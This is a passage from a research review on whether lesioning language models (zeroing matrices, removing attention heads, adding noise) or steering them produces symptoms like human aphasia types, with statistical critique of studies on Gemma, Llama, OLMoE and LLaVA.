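Roll and colleagues also paired each feed-forward lesion with the attention lesion in the same stratum that had the closest response length, and the distance was 3.25 points. It was 4.60 when they matched on symptom burden and 4.22 when they matched on both. Shorter answers or more symptoms overall therefore don't seem to explain the contrast. But each feed-forward lesion had only four possible partners, and the matches were loose. Pairs matched on length still differed by 0.70 standard deviations on average.

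They also adjusted statistically for two surface features, length and lexical diversity (the share of distinct words), which reduced the distance to 2.52 points. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference for some symptoms. Perseveration became 1.74 points more common after attention damage, while unclear meaning was still more common after feed-forward damage, by 1.13 points. This crossed pattern did not appear in the raw averages. It is hard to interpret because repetition itself lowers lexical diversity, so the adjustment removes part of the symptom it is supposed to leave intact.

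**Matched internal disturbance.** The strictest checks compare what the lesions do inside the model. One uses KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities P and Q differ over the possible next tokens t:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log( P(t) / Q(t) )

The KL divergence between the intact and damaged models is zero when they give every token the same probability. Roll and colleagues took 96 feed-forward lesions (two models, four layers, three matrices and four severities) and paired each with the attention lesion in the same layer whose KL divergence was closest. A mild gate lesion could therefore be paired with a severe value lesion. The typical pair differed in divergence by only about 5%, yet the median distance between their symptom profiles was 28.3 points. Matching instead on the change in the final hidden state also gave 28.3 points, and matching on both measures gave 27.2.

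Roll and colleagues conclude that a difference in the size of the disturbance alone is a less plausible explanation for the different symptoms. However, they matched disturbance size in only one Gemma and one Llama model, and they measured it by divergence at the next token, while the symptoms emerge over as many as 80 tokens. Below full severity, the random masks used to measure the disturbance may also differ from the masks that produced the scored text.

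*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) introduces a stricter control for image-recognition models. Replacing a block's output with its average adds a change to the residual stream. For comparison, Kousar and Zia shuffled the entries of that change and added it at the same place. The shuffled change had the same size but no longer matched what the block had computed.

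In the smallest MambaVision model, real and shuffled lesions lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, with an average difference between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. This is partly because single lesions lowered this model's accuracy by only about a third of a point. In DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, real lesions lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones. A lesion's effect can therefore depend mostly on its location in one architecture and mostly on what it removes in another. None of Roll and colleagues' controls separates these two factors, although comparing matrices within one layer does keep depth constant.

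Replacing lesioned values with their mean instead of zero tests only whether the zeros themselves cause the symptoms. Li and Subramani list other substitutes, such as a component's activity on a different input or a constant chosen to do the least harm. In Roll and colleagues' check on Gemma, using the matrix mean changed the KL divergence by only about 2%.

In lesions of units rather than weights, the choice between zero and mean replacement matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that the two methods produce nearly identical patterns of harm in five models, including Llama and Mistral (correlations of at least 0.988), but the correlation is 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In GPT-2, average activity is often far from zero. Comparing the two methods can show that a pattern of harm in one model isn't an artefact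 of zeroing, but it can't show that two lesions did equal damage.

### How much of a distance is noise?

The 28-point distance can't be compared with the 3.73-point average. The average combines 360 lists of differences, so positive and negative errors largely cancel before its length is calculated. The 28-point figure is the median of distances between single conditions, and errors in those distances can't cancel. *Representational models*, an article on comparing patterns of brain activity, explains that calculating a distance squares the noise, so noise always adds to it.

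Chance could account for much of the 28-point distance, because each condition has only 20 responses. Across all the damaged models' text, Gemini marked repetition loops in 43.4% of responses, drift off topic in 39.4% and unclear meaning in 14.4%. If two lesions had exactly these rates and each response were an independent draw, chance would typically put their profiles roughly 25 points apart on these three symptoms alone. The real figure is probably lower, because both lesions were tested on the same prompts and some prompts bring out the same symptom whatever the damage. Still, a distance of 28 points means little without a baseline, such as the distance between two attention lesions matched in the same way.

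The 3.73-point average changes little when we account for this objection. Kousar and Zia correct their squared effects by subtracting the variance due to sampling. Making the same correction with the intervals for the eight symptoms in the table above lowers the average only to about 3.5 points, if we treat the strata as independent. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes a more general remedy, which is to estimate the list of differences twice from independent data, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The errors in the two lists are unrelated, so the result is not biased upwards and can be negative when there is no real difference.

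Unlike the matched pairs, the mask-seed check has a baseline, which is the difference between two random masks of the same matrix. With Gemma 4 as the scorer, that difference was 13.5 points, while key and feed-forward lesions were 17.3 points apart. Because noise adds in squares, we subtract the squares and take the square root, which leaves roughly 11 points for the component itself. That is a respectable difference, but it comes from 18 comparisons in two layers of one model, all at 75% severity.

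This check also found something close to a double dissociation. After key lesions, 22.5% of responses had short and simplified utterances and 1.7% drifted off topic, compared with 9.2% and 13.3% after gate lesions. The total number of symptoms was similar, at 0.242 per response for key lesions and 0.275 for gate lesions, so one lesion type causing more symptoms overall can't explain the opposite patterns. However, the same scorer marked at least one symptom in 20% of the intact model's responses, so the lesions may not have caused many of the symptoms it marked after key damage. Gemini's labels for the full study also show the opposite result for short utterances, which were slightly more common after feed-forward damage.

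### Amount and kind in single heads

Studies of attention heads give further reason to suspect that lesions differ in how much damage they do, not in which symptoms they cause. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* used a classifier to rate how much a damaged model's story resembled Broca's aphasia (sparse, ungrammatical speech) or Wernicke's aphasia (fluent but senseless speech). When removing a head made the story more Broca-like, it usually made it more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93 across heads. The researchers also assembled a set of heads to produce each type, and the two sets shared a median of 54% of the smaller set. If heads contributed to distinct symptoms, we would expect a much weaker correlation. Most heads seem to differ in how abnormal the text becomes without them, at least as this classifier measures it.

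An attention head can be important to a task without being specialised for it. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, chose the five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal most harmed a task of copying a word from earlier in the prompt. On new examples of the task, removing any one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, against 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. The chosen heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic by 0.139, but randomly chosen heads matched or exceeded that margin in about 8% of draws. In a larger rerun, the margin fell to 0.056 and random heads matched it 27% of the time, so the evidence that the chosen heads mattered for copying in particular did not hold up. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the same procedure did find heads that mattered more for copying (p = .001).

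## Do lesioned models reproduce human types of aphasia?

Comparing lesions across model families requires a common standard. Attention head numbers don't correspond between models, and symptom labels depend heavily on the scorer, but human types of aphasia might work. If damage produced the same few types in many models, researchers could compare the lesions that make Llama and Gemma Broca-like, even if those lesions were in different parts of each model.

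Broca's aphasia makes speech sparse and ungrammatical but leaves comprehension fairly intact, while Wernicke's leaves speech fluent but senseless. Other types include anomic aphasia (mainly trouble finding words) and global aphasia (severe problems with almost all language use). Roll and colleagues warn that these labels are coarse and that patients who share one can have quite different symptoms.

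### Lesions chosen to imitate a type

Wang and Li (2025), in *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, damaged VisualCLA, a Chinese model that accepts images, and had it describe the "Cookie Theft" picture, a standard drawing in aphasia tests. They chose which weights to damage by training the model on healthy speakers' descriptions and finding the weights with the largest gradients, meaning those that training pushed most strongly to change. They lesioned the top 1% of these weights in each of the model's 224 submodules (seven per layer). They then compared the output with descriptions of the same picture by 51 Mandarin-speaking patients, measuring its resemblance separately to the speech of the 16 with Broca's aphasia, the 11 with Wernicke's and the 24 with global aphasia.

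Damage to 16 submodules gave Broca-like output, damage to 5 gave Wernicke-like output and damage to 3 gave output like global aphasia. Wang and Li conclude that Broca's aphasia is the hardest type to reproduce, because it took damage to more submodules. This follows only if all 16 had to be damaged together. If they lesioned the submodules one at a time, as their description suggests, each of the 16 lesions was enough to produce Broca-like output, which makes it the easiest type to reproduce.

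The match with global aphasia is also doubtful. The damaged model produced random symbols such as "t-000}", which no patient would say. A researcher who looks for the aphasia type that a text most resembles will always find one, even if the text doesn't closely resemble any of them.

When Wang and Li disabled whole layers or single heads, the model's output was closest to Wernicke's aphasia. On BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, the averages across layers were 0.63 for Wernicke's, 0.60 for Broca's and 0.57 for global aphasia. They don't give these scores for the undamaged model, whose output is also fluent and might well be closest to Wernicke's aphasia too. *Emergent modularity in large language models*, a 2025 preprint, comes from the same project, so it isn't separate evidence.

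Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, used patients' speech to choose what to damage. They studied two related models. OLMoE has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight of them for any one token, while OLMo is dense, meaning that it has a single feed-forward block per layer and no experts. They trained one copy of each model on 313 samples of speech from people with Broca's aphasia and another on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's. They then scored each component u, an expert in OLMoE or a group of neurons in OLMo:

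score(u) = Σ |g × w|

Here w is a weight in the component, g is that weight's gradient, and the sum is over all the component's weights and all training steps. A component scores highly if its weights and their gradients are large. Wang and colleagues destroyed up to 2% of the components, starting with the highest-scoring, by either setting their outputs to zero or overwriting their weights with random numbers. In OLMoE, 2% is about 20 of 1,024 experts.

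To measure the harm, they used text-only items from the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test with four parts: spontaneous speech (SS), comprehension (C), repetition (R) and naming (N). The test combines them into an Aphasia Quotient:

AQ = 2 × (SS + C/12 + R/10 + N/4)

Spontaneous speech is worth up to 20 points and the other three parts up to 10 each. The total is then doubled, so the maximum score is 100. A score below 93.8 counts as aphasia.

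The undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82. Larger lesions lowered the score further, and lesioning components chosen from patients' speech lowered it more than lesioning the same number chosen at random. In the dense model, the Broca and Wernicke lesions soon produced similarly low scores. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion lowered the score faster, and the gap was widest at a lesion size of around 2%. Wang and colleagues infer that a mixture-of-experts model keeps the functions behind the two types of aphasia more separate than a dense model does.

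A score below the cut-off is very weak evidence of aphasia here, because the undamaged models score only 0.17 to 1.02 points above it and almost any lesion with a measurable effect would push them below. Clinicians set the cut-off for people taking the full spoken test, and a text-only version with fewer items may well need a different one.

The bigger problem is that the Aphasia Quotient measures the severity of an impairment, not its type. Clinicians tell Broca's from Wernicke's aphasia by the pattern of scores across the parts of the test, which the total doesn't show. The gap between the two curves in OLMoE could therefore mean only that one set of experts is more important than the other. The October 2026 study of attention heads gives some reason to suspect this, because when removing a head made a story more Broca-like, it usually made the story more Wernicke-like too.

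The comparison with random lesions has a similar weakness. Components with large weights and large gradients probably matter for any kind of text, so destroying them should do more harm than destroying random ones, whatever speech the researchers trained the model on. A better control would be to rank components by training on healthy speech, as Wang and Li did, and then check whether lesions based on patient speech cause a different kind of breakdown.

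Two other results provide evidence about aphasia type. A classifier recognised the intended type in 80 to 95% of texts, but those texts came from the copies trained to imitate patients, not from the lesioned models. Wang and colleagues also compare replies to "How are you today?" After a Broca lesion, OLMoE answered only "Yes", and after a Wernicke lesion, OLMo answered "You are not an AI model." These replies resemble the two types, but they answer a single question, and a one-word answer can have many causes.

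### Matching individual patients

Picture naming allows a more detailed comparison, because clinicians have long sorted naming errors into standard categories. Yang and colleagues' noise lesions of LLaVA produced errors of meaning and then invented words. The researchers also tried to reproduce the errors of 278 individual patients. They counted each patient's responses in seven categories: correct names, failures to respond and five kinds of wrong name. They then ran 4,000 combinations of layer, noise level and share of units damaged, each with 50 random seeds, and searched the 200,000 runs for the closest match to each patient. They counted a category as matched if the difference between the model's score and the patient's was within the range by which patients' scores vary when they retake the test.

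For 97.8% of patients, the search found a run that matched at least six of the seven categories, but a close match is not very surprising with 200,000 runs to choose from. When Yang and colleagues kept each patient's best combination and took the median result over the 50 seeds, the share of patients with such a match fell to 55.8%.

They also tested how many matches would occur without a search. With five combinations drawn at random, 34.9% of patients had a match in at least six categories. This fell to 25.8% when the researchers scrambled the data so that each category kept its usual range but lost its connection to the others. The way errors go together in the damaged model therefore resembles the way they go together in patients, but only modestly. When a match required only five categories, the original data did no better than the scrambled data (62.7% against 63.4%).

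The method of damage also affected how well the models matched patients. In an earlier comparison with 81 patients, adding noise to the weights matched 80.7% of patients in at least six of the seven categories, while setting weights to zero matched 54.2%. For all seven categories, the figures were 36.5% with noise and 6.7% with zeroing. A human-like profile obtained with noise may therefore not reappear in the many studies that set weights to zero.

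Patients often say a real word that sounds like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat", but the lesioned model rarely did. These errors made up about 12% of the patients' responses, but at most about 3.5% of the model's when averaged over layers. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the model not indexing words by sound. Four of the six patients without a good match mainly made this kind of error.

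This study provides little evidence about types of aphasia, even where the match is good. Diagnosing a type requires tests of repetition and comprehension as well as naming. Yang and colleagues also had no type labels for the full group, so they restrict their claim to individual naming profiles.

A model could also reproduce a patient's error counts while failing on entirely different pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, examined this by comparing LLaVA with 88 patients on 175 pictures. For each of eight response categories, they calculated the rank correlation between the patients' and LLaVA's rates across the pictures. It was 0.50 for correct names and between 0.32 and 0.44 for five kinds of failure, including errors of meaning. For sound-alike words and for invented words unrelated to the target, it was about 0.1,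 no more than chance would explain. The researchers had predicted these two mismatches because LLaVA has no stage that assembles words from sounds.

Much of this agreement may come from how hard the pictures are to name. A stethoscope, for example, is hard for both the patients and the damaged model, and a hard picture can produce several kinds of failure in both. But leaving aside failures to respond, the patients' most frequent kind of error on a picture was never the model's. Yang and colleagues also ran four smaller models of 7 billion weights, whose correlations with patients for correct names were 0.21 to 0.27. The difficulty of the pictures therefore carries over to the smaller models to some extent, but Yang and colleagues didn't report whether the individual kinds of error do.

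In the most ambitious comparison, Fridriksson and colleagues linked LLaVA's errors to regions of the human brain. They first used formulas to predict, from patients' errors, how much damage each patient had in 24 brain regions. They then applied the same formulas to the damaged model's errors, which gave an imaginary brain lesion for the model. Finally, they compared this lesion with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's.

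The imaginary lesion resembled those of the matched patients more than those of randomly chosen patients in 67.1% of 1,987 naming conditions and 68.3% of 2,228 sentence-completion conditions. Chance would give about 50%. The improvement was small. For naming, the correlation rose by a mean of 0.013 and a median of 0.073.

This result may reflect the patient data more than the model. The formulas already link errors to brain damage, so an error profile typed in by hand would probably also yield a lesion like those of patients with similar errors. Profiles invented within the human range would have been a useful control. Errors of meaning and errors of sound pointed to different brain pathways, as they do in patients, but Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern may come from the human data behind the formulas. Two of the researchers own stakes in companies that hold patents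 on the method.

### Patients and models on the same checklist

Roll and colleagues compared patients and models without looking for the best match. They took 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, 1,000 from each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia. Gemini scored these texts with the same checklist used for the lesioned models' responses, leaving out two symptoms that concern pauses.

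Semantic symptoms averaged 17.6% in the human texts and 4.4% in the models' responses, while syntactic symptoms averaged 18.5% and 1.1%. Trouble finding words appeared in 22.2% of the human texts and 0.3% of the responses. Repetition loops were more common in the responses, at 43.4% compared with 10.9% in the human texts.

However, the patients had talked about their lives or told stories, while the models had also answered yes/no questions and copied words. Roll and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only human narratives and the models' longer responses. The figures are the average rates of the symptoms in each category.

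| Category | Undamaged models | Lesioned models | Human narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 32.3% | 33.4% | 14.2% |
| Semantic | 4.4% | 4.3% | 18.3% |
| Syntactic | 1.1% | 1.3% | 17.7% |
| Fluency | 0.0% | 1.3% | 15.0% |
| Phonological | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.6% |

The narrower comparison gives the same contrast, but the lesioned models had almost the same rates on average as the undamaged ones, so most of the difference between people and lesioned models was there before any damage. Part of it is probably due to the difference between speech and writing, since transcripts of speech contain false starts and unfinished sentences that edited text does not. The averages show that a typical lesion doesn't make a model resemble a patient, but a few severe lesions still could.

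Aphasia types are defined by symptoms that occur together, so Roll and colleagues also looked at combinations of symptoms. They used the 561 texts that speech-language pathologists had labelled to validate the checklist, so this analysis does not rely on Gemini. Under a fixed rule for the classical types, 50 of the 306 human texts fitted a type, but none of the 255 model texts did. At the human rate, about 42 model texts would have fitted one. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with three in the model texts.

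This is the strongest evidence against human types in lesioned models, though the sample limits it. The lesions that produced those texts erased at most 40% of the weights they targeted, and a text with few symptoms can't fit a type that requires several. The rule is also strict, since five out of six human texts didn't meet it either.

In the larger set of responses scored by Gemini, symptoms that occurred together in people also tended to occur together in models (the correlation between the two sets of pairings was 0.37). But this held only when the models always picked the most probable token. With sampling and a repetition penalty, the correlation was 0.04, which is no evidence of a match.

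Roll and colleagues found some resemblance. They compared the average profile of each of the six human groups with that of each of the seven matrices, using cosine similarity after subtracting each profile's own mean. Broca's aphasia was closest to gate lesions (0.67), Wernicke's to up lesions (0.59) and anomic aphasia to key lesions (0.81). Some of the 42 similarities will be high by chance. After they corrected for this, only the match between anomic aphasia and the key matrix remained significant (p = .014).

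Even this match is hard to interpret as evidence of a specific type of aphasia, because people without aphasia were also closest to key lesions (0.70). A key lesion may resemble anomic aphasia mainly because both leave much of language intact.

Roll and colleagues used a further test that needs no symptom labels. They measured the probability Gemma 3-1B assigned to 50 texts by people with aphasia and 50 by people without it. The undamaged model assigned patients' texts a lower probability, by 0.56 standard deviations. If a lesion made the model's own language more aphasic, this gap should shrink. The gap was 0.52 after a key lesion and 0.54 after a gate lesion, so it hardly changed. They tried only these two lesions, both in layer 10.

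### The nearest type and the whole profile

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose one type of aphasia causes short utterances in 50% of responses and unclear meaning in 10%, and another type causes the reverse. A lesioned model produces short utterances in 5% of responses, unclear meaning in 1% and repetition loops in 60%. The model is closer to the first type than to the second, and this might hold each time the researcher repeats the lesion. But its main fault is repetition loops, which neither type has, and someone who read its text without a list of types would be unlikely to think of aphasia.

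Wang and colleagues could therefore be right that some lesions push a model towards one type of aphasia rather than another, while Roll and colleagues are right that the full set of symptoms differs from human aphasia. Roll and colleagues say this about their own matches. The full set matters more for comparing model families, because two models that break down in quite different ways can receive the same label if a researcher reports only the nearest type.

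The positive studies also cover too few models to show that aphasia types recur across models. Wang and Li used only VisualCLA, and Fridriksson and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used the same LLaVA model to match patients. VisualCLA and LLaVA's language component both derive from Meta's LLaMA. The work on experts used only OLMoE, which the earlier *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) also used.

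The only direct comparison of two designs is between OLMoE and dense OLMo, which have the same developer, number of layers, tokenizer and training corpus. The Broca and Wernicke lesions had increasingly different effects on the Aphasia Quotient in one model and nearly the same effect in the other. If the distinction between the lesions can differ this much between such similar models, it can't yet be used to compare Llama with Gemma.

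## Does a lesion cause the same symptoms on new prompts?

If erasing a matrix makes a model drift off topic when it describes a scene, the model might also drift when it talks about its first job. Two studies have tested whether symptoms carry over between prompts in this way, and their results seem at first to disagree. Roll and colleagues found that the effects of feed-forward and attention damage differed in much the same way across 20 prompts. A later study found that lesions chosen to imitate a type of aphasia on one prompt almost never imitated it on another.

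### Twenty prompts from one battery

For each of 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, Roll and colleagues listed how much more common each symptom was after feed-forward damage than after attention damage. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each prompt's list and the list for all prompts together. It was positive for 18 of the 20 prompts and ranged from −0.009 to 0.870. The lowest value is practically zero, so no prompt showed the opposite pattern.

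The count of 18 is weaker evidence than it looks, because each prompt is also part of the pooled list. Even if the 20 prompts had nothing in common, each would have a cosine of about 0.22 (1/√20) with their average, and most of the 20 values would be positive. To avoid this problem, Roll and colleagues ran a second test. They reversed the signs of the differences for some prompts but not others, in many combinations, and recalculated the average profile distance each time. The real distance was 3.20 points, and fewer than one in 10,000 combinations matched it (p < .0001), so the prompts do share a pattern.

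Roll and colleagues also checked whether a single prompt was responsible for their result. The six symptoms they highlight were on average 1.25 points more common after feed-forward damage, and this difference stayed between 1.18 and 1.38 points when they left out one prompt at a time. The result therefore doesn't depend on any one prompt. But this doesn't show that every prompt agrees, because removing one of 20 prompts can hardly change the average. If all prompts had equal weight, the figure of 1.38 would mean that the symptoms were about 1.2 points less common after feed-forward damage on the omitted prompt.

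The contrast also appears in different kinds of prompt. The profile distance was 4.12 points for requests for connected text and 3.84 for short-answer items. Both exceed the 3.73 points for all prompts together, so the two lists of differences must partly cancel when averaged. By a rough calculation, the cosine between them is about 0.76, so the symptoms that separate the two kinds of damage are similar but not identical in connected text and short answers. Individual models were less consistent, with 77 of 97 combinations of model and prompt agreeing with the overall direction.

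All 20 prompts come from one battery, and only five require connected text. Roll and colleagues don't even extend the result to the battery's other prompts. Their few tests outside the battery measured accuracy on pairs of sentences, not symptoms.

The stable result is also an average over hundreds of lesions, and finding the same average on more prompts of the same kind would not show whether any one lesion has consistent symptoms. Feed-forward lesions as a group could differ from attention lesions in the same way on every prompt, even if each lesion caused repetition on one prompt and invented words on the next. Each lesion produced one response per prompt, which is too little to tell whether its symptoms are stable.

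### A search for lesions that imitate a type

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) tests individual lesions from one prompt on others. The researchers asked 11 models from four families (GPT-2, Llama-2, Pythia and Qwen3.5) to tell the story of Cinderella and to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, two requests that clinicians also give patients. For each model and request, they looked for attention heads whose removal would make the answer resemble aphasia of any type, Broca's aphasia or Wernicke's aphasia. This gave 66 settings (11 models, two requests and three targets).

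They trained a classifier to judge the answers. It gives each text a probability for each of five classes:

- healthy speech
- conduction or anomic aphasia, which are hard to tell apart without a repetition test
- Broca's aphasia
- Wernicke's aphasia
- "model scrambles", meaning machine-like gibberish such as stray brackets and looping fragments of words, or stock chatbot apologies.

The last class matters because a classifier without it has to label broken text as either healthy or aphasic. An earlier version with only those two classes picked out three heads in Llama-2-7B-chat. With these heads removed, the model replied to the Cinderella prompt with a request for details about "your company".

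The classifier learned from 2,584 transcripts of patients and healthy speakers, plus 259 scrambles. It uses a numerical summary of the whole text and 14 simple features, such as average utterance length. It correctly classified 83.3% of held-out texts that had no duplicate in the data, but recognised only 38% of 79 transcripts of Wernicke's aphasia. Accuracy on new speakers is probably lower, because about 89% of the human test transcripts came from speakers who also appeared in the training data.

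The search for heads had three steps:

1. Remove each head alone, let the model answer, and record the classifier's probability for the target. Rank the heads by this probability.
2. Remove the top head, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until the probability passes 0.5.
3. Put heads back, singly or in groups, as long as the probability stays above 0.5. Stop when the return of any single head would bring it to 0.5 or below.

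To remove a head, the researchers set its output to zero throughout the prompt and the answer. For Cinderella, they also rejected a lesion if the model then denied knowing the story. They made an exception for one model that denied knowing the story even without a lesion.

The search reached its target in 54 of the 66 settings: all 22 for aphasia of any type, 15 of 22 for Broca's and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's. The other 12 produced scrambles. The sets ranged in size from 1 to 578 heads. Removing 101 of the 1,600 heads in Llama-2-13B-chat reduced its story to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me.", which the classifier rated as Broca's aphasia with a probability of 0.89. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers to the two requests, so the labels seem fairly sound on the prompts used for the search.

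### What carried over

The researchers then tested each of the 54 lesions on prompts they had not used in the search: the other narrative, five requests for connected text from the Text Aphasia Battery, and the battery's 15 short-answer items. They also used two subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

The lesions also caused symptoms on new prompts. In the connected text, which a DeepSeek model scored, the damaged models showed a median of 2.7 of the battery's 19 symptoms per answer, compared with 0.0 for the intact models. The number rose after 50 of the 54 lesions. No human checked these labels, but the other two measures don't depend on a language model's judgement. The damaged models got a median of 4 of the 15 short answers right, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. On MMLU, the probability of the correct letter typically fell to less than half its value before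 the lesion. Both Llama-2 models had answered about 70% of the world history questions correctly, and every lesion reduced this to between 20 and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The targeted type was almost entirely absent. The table shows how often an answer matched the type that the search had aimed for.

| Target of the search | Prompt used for the search | Other narrative | Connected text from the battery |
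|---|---|---|---|
| Aphasia of any type | 22 of 22 settings | 1 of 21 answers | 11 of 107 answers |
| Broca's or Wernicke's | 32 of 44 settings | 0 of 32 answers | 1 of 152 answers |

Across the two specific types, 1 of 184 scored answers to new prompts matched the target. The match came from a Wernicke lesion in Pythia-2.8B, found on the Cinderella prompt, which also made the answer to "Tell me about your first job" resemble Wernicke's aphasia. Answers to new prompts matched the broader target slightly more often, about one time in ten, as we would expect when any of three classes counts as a match.

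### Why a lesion can fit a single answer

The models used greedy decoding, so each lesion gave one answer to the prompt, and the search checked only whether that answer passed the threshold. It did not select for heads that would have a similar effect on a second prompt.

The search also had many chances to succeed. In Llama-2-13B-chat, the ranking required 1,600 answers, and pruning could use up to 15,000 more. Suppose a certain kind of damage makes 2% of answers look like Broca's aphasia, more or less at random. Someone who tries 1,000 such lesions on one prompt will find about 20 that work, but each of those 20 has only a 2% chance of working on a new prompt. This is overfitting, in which the lesion suits accidental features of the example used to choose it.

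The smallest lesions had little effect beyond the original request. In four settings, all in Pythia-2.8B or Pythia-6.9B, the search found a single head whose removal made the answer to that request resemble aphasia. With that head removed, the models' connected text showed at most 0.4 symptoms per answer. The models got as many short answers right as before, or slightly more, and their MMLU scores didn't change. If these heads were important for producing language, we would expect removing them to do some damage on these other tests.

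The larger lesions are fragile. The researchers restored one head's normal output while the model read the prompt, leaving the rest of the lesion in place. In the median lesion, this removed the targeted type for 83% of the heads. But most of the resulting answers were worse. The classifier labelled 80% of them scrambles and only 13% healthy speech. The researchers conclude that the heads form a circuit and produce the aphasia-like answer together. But a combination of heads that suited one answer by chance would behave the same way, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right. Pruning also makes some fragility inevitable, because it leaves most lesions just above the threshold.

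A search can also exploit flaws in the classifier. An alternative method, which sampled whole sets of heads, repeatedly made Pythia models answer the Cinderella request with "I don't know, but it's a good one!" The classifier gave this grammatical reply a probability of 0.575 for Broca's aphasia, apparently because it is short. The main search never found that answer, but it counted "You have to ask for it!" as a success in reply to the sandwich request.

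Other search methods did little better at finding lesions that caused the same type on new prompts. Across all the methods tried on the seven older models (all except Qwen3.5), only three of the 299 successful lesions tested on the battery's connected text had an average target probability above 0.5. On the other narrative, 24 of 282 reached the target.

More data may help, based on one comparison. Some methods learned which heads to weaken from hundreds of transcripts, although the classifier still chose the final version based on one answer. Five such lesions succeeded by partially weakening heads, and their median target probability on the battery's prompts was 0.114, compared with 0.009 for the main search. However, all five had the broader target of any aphasia, so the comparison is uneven.

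A more direct test would score each candidate lesion on many prompts during the search. The researchers came closest to this when they combined the heads found on Cinderella with those found on the sandwich request, for nine pairs of lesions. In Pythia-1B, the combined lesion produced aphasia-like answers to both requests, even after pruning from 23 heads to 16. The other eight combinations failed, most of them by producing scrambles on both requests. A single lesion can therefore work on two prompts, at least for the broad target, but merging two separate lesions rarely produces one that does.

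Roll and colleagues' result doesn't have this weakness. They damaged every type of matrix in every layer of their models, whatever the effect, so they could not have selected lesions that happened to suit a prompt.

### Could the classifier be at fault?

The damaged models may have produced Broca-like answers to the new prompts that the classifier missed. All its human training texts were about Cinderella or sandwiches, and some of its 14 features are closely tied to those subjects. One counts 33 nouns from the two tasks. Another counts words ending in "-ly" as a stand-in for adverbs, but 73% of these words in the sandwich transcripts are "jelly". Such features are of little use for classifying an answer about a first job or a childhood memory.

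The researchers' main evidence against this objection comes from steering, in which they left the model intact and added a direction to its activations. They first let the model read the transcripts of patients and healthy speakers as if they were its own answers. They then calculated

v = average hidden state for patients − average hidden state for healthy speakers

using either the Broca or the Wernicke transcripts for the patients. While the model read a prompt and answered it, they added a multiple of v to the hidden state at one layer. They chose the layer and the multiple on one narrative and then tested the same setting on six other prompts: the second narrative and the battery's five requests for connected text.

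The classifier found the targeted type in 67 of 153 steered answers to new prompts, but in only 1 of 139 lesioned answers from the same seven models. At the steered rate, it would have found the type in about 61 of the lesioned answers. The steered results show that the classifier can recognise both types outside its two familiar subjects, even if it misses some cases.

Human experts confirmed that steering produced more than general disorder. At least one of two experts recognised Broca's aphasia in 44 of 76 answers steered towards it, but in only 13 of 77 steered towards Wernicke's. They recognised Wernicke's aphasia in 44 of the 77 answers steered towards it and in 9 of the 76 steered towards Broca's, again counting an answer if either expert recognised the type. This criterion is lenient, but equally so for both types of steering.

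The results in the table above allow a simpler reply to the objection. The classifier was trained on both narratives, so its training data covered the sandwich even when the search had used Cinderella. Yet none of the 32 Broca and Wernicke lesions produced its aphasia type on the other narrative. In their introduction, the researchers attribute the lesions' limited reach to the classifier's training data, but that can't be the whole explanation if the types failed to carry over between two narratives in that data.

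The experts labelled the steered answers to new prompts but not the lesioned ones. The lesioned answers may also have shown only weak symptoms of the intended aphasia type on the original prompt. The researchers compared the models' answers with human transcripts and scrambles, using a text encoder that had never seen the aphasia labels. Among the ten texts most similar to each Cinderella answer steered towards Broca's aphasia, 57% on average were Broca transcripts. For answers lesioned towards Broca's aphasia, only 33% were Broca transcripts and 53% were scrambles. The researchers note that the encoder may simply place all fragmented text close together. But if the similarity scores are accurate, many lesions had produced text that only narrowly passed as Broca's aphasia, so there were few symptoms of that type to carry over to new prompts.

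Steering used far more data than the search for heads and had far fewer opportunities to overfit, and either difference could explain much of the gap in results. Steering's success therefore doesn't prove that adding a direction is inherently better than removing heads. The Broca direction for Cinderella averages over 273 patient transcripts and 395 healthy ones, and the researchers chose its setting from only 64 combinations of layer and strength. When searching for heads, they judged thousands of lesions by a single answer.

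A steering vector's effect can also depend on the prompts it comes from. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares two kinds of vector that push a model towards a task such as giving antonyms. Function vectors had the larger effect when the researchers extracted them from prompts in the same format as the test prompts, but often lost that effect when they came from French or multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors had a smaller effect in the matching format but kept it more often in the others. We would also expect a lesion tuned to a single answer to have a stronger effect in its original setting but transfer less well to others.

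Steering that works on average can still fail on many individual prompts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors derived from the same data with seven types of prompt had similar average effects, although some pointed in almost unrelated directions (cosines from 0.07 to 0.86). For all seven types, the effect varied widely between individual examples. The 67 matches in 153 answers are consistent with this, since the classifier did not find the intended type in more than half of the steered answers.

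### General damage and a specific type

Broca and Wernicke lesions share many heads (a median of 54% of the smaller set), which is another reason why a lesion might still do damage on new prompts without causing the same type of symptoms. The search found both lesions for the same model and request in 13 cases. Two random sets of a and b heads from a model with N heads would share ab/N heads on average. The 13 pairs would therefore share about 165 heads in total by chance, but they shared 517.

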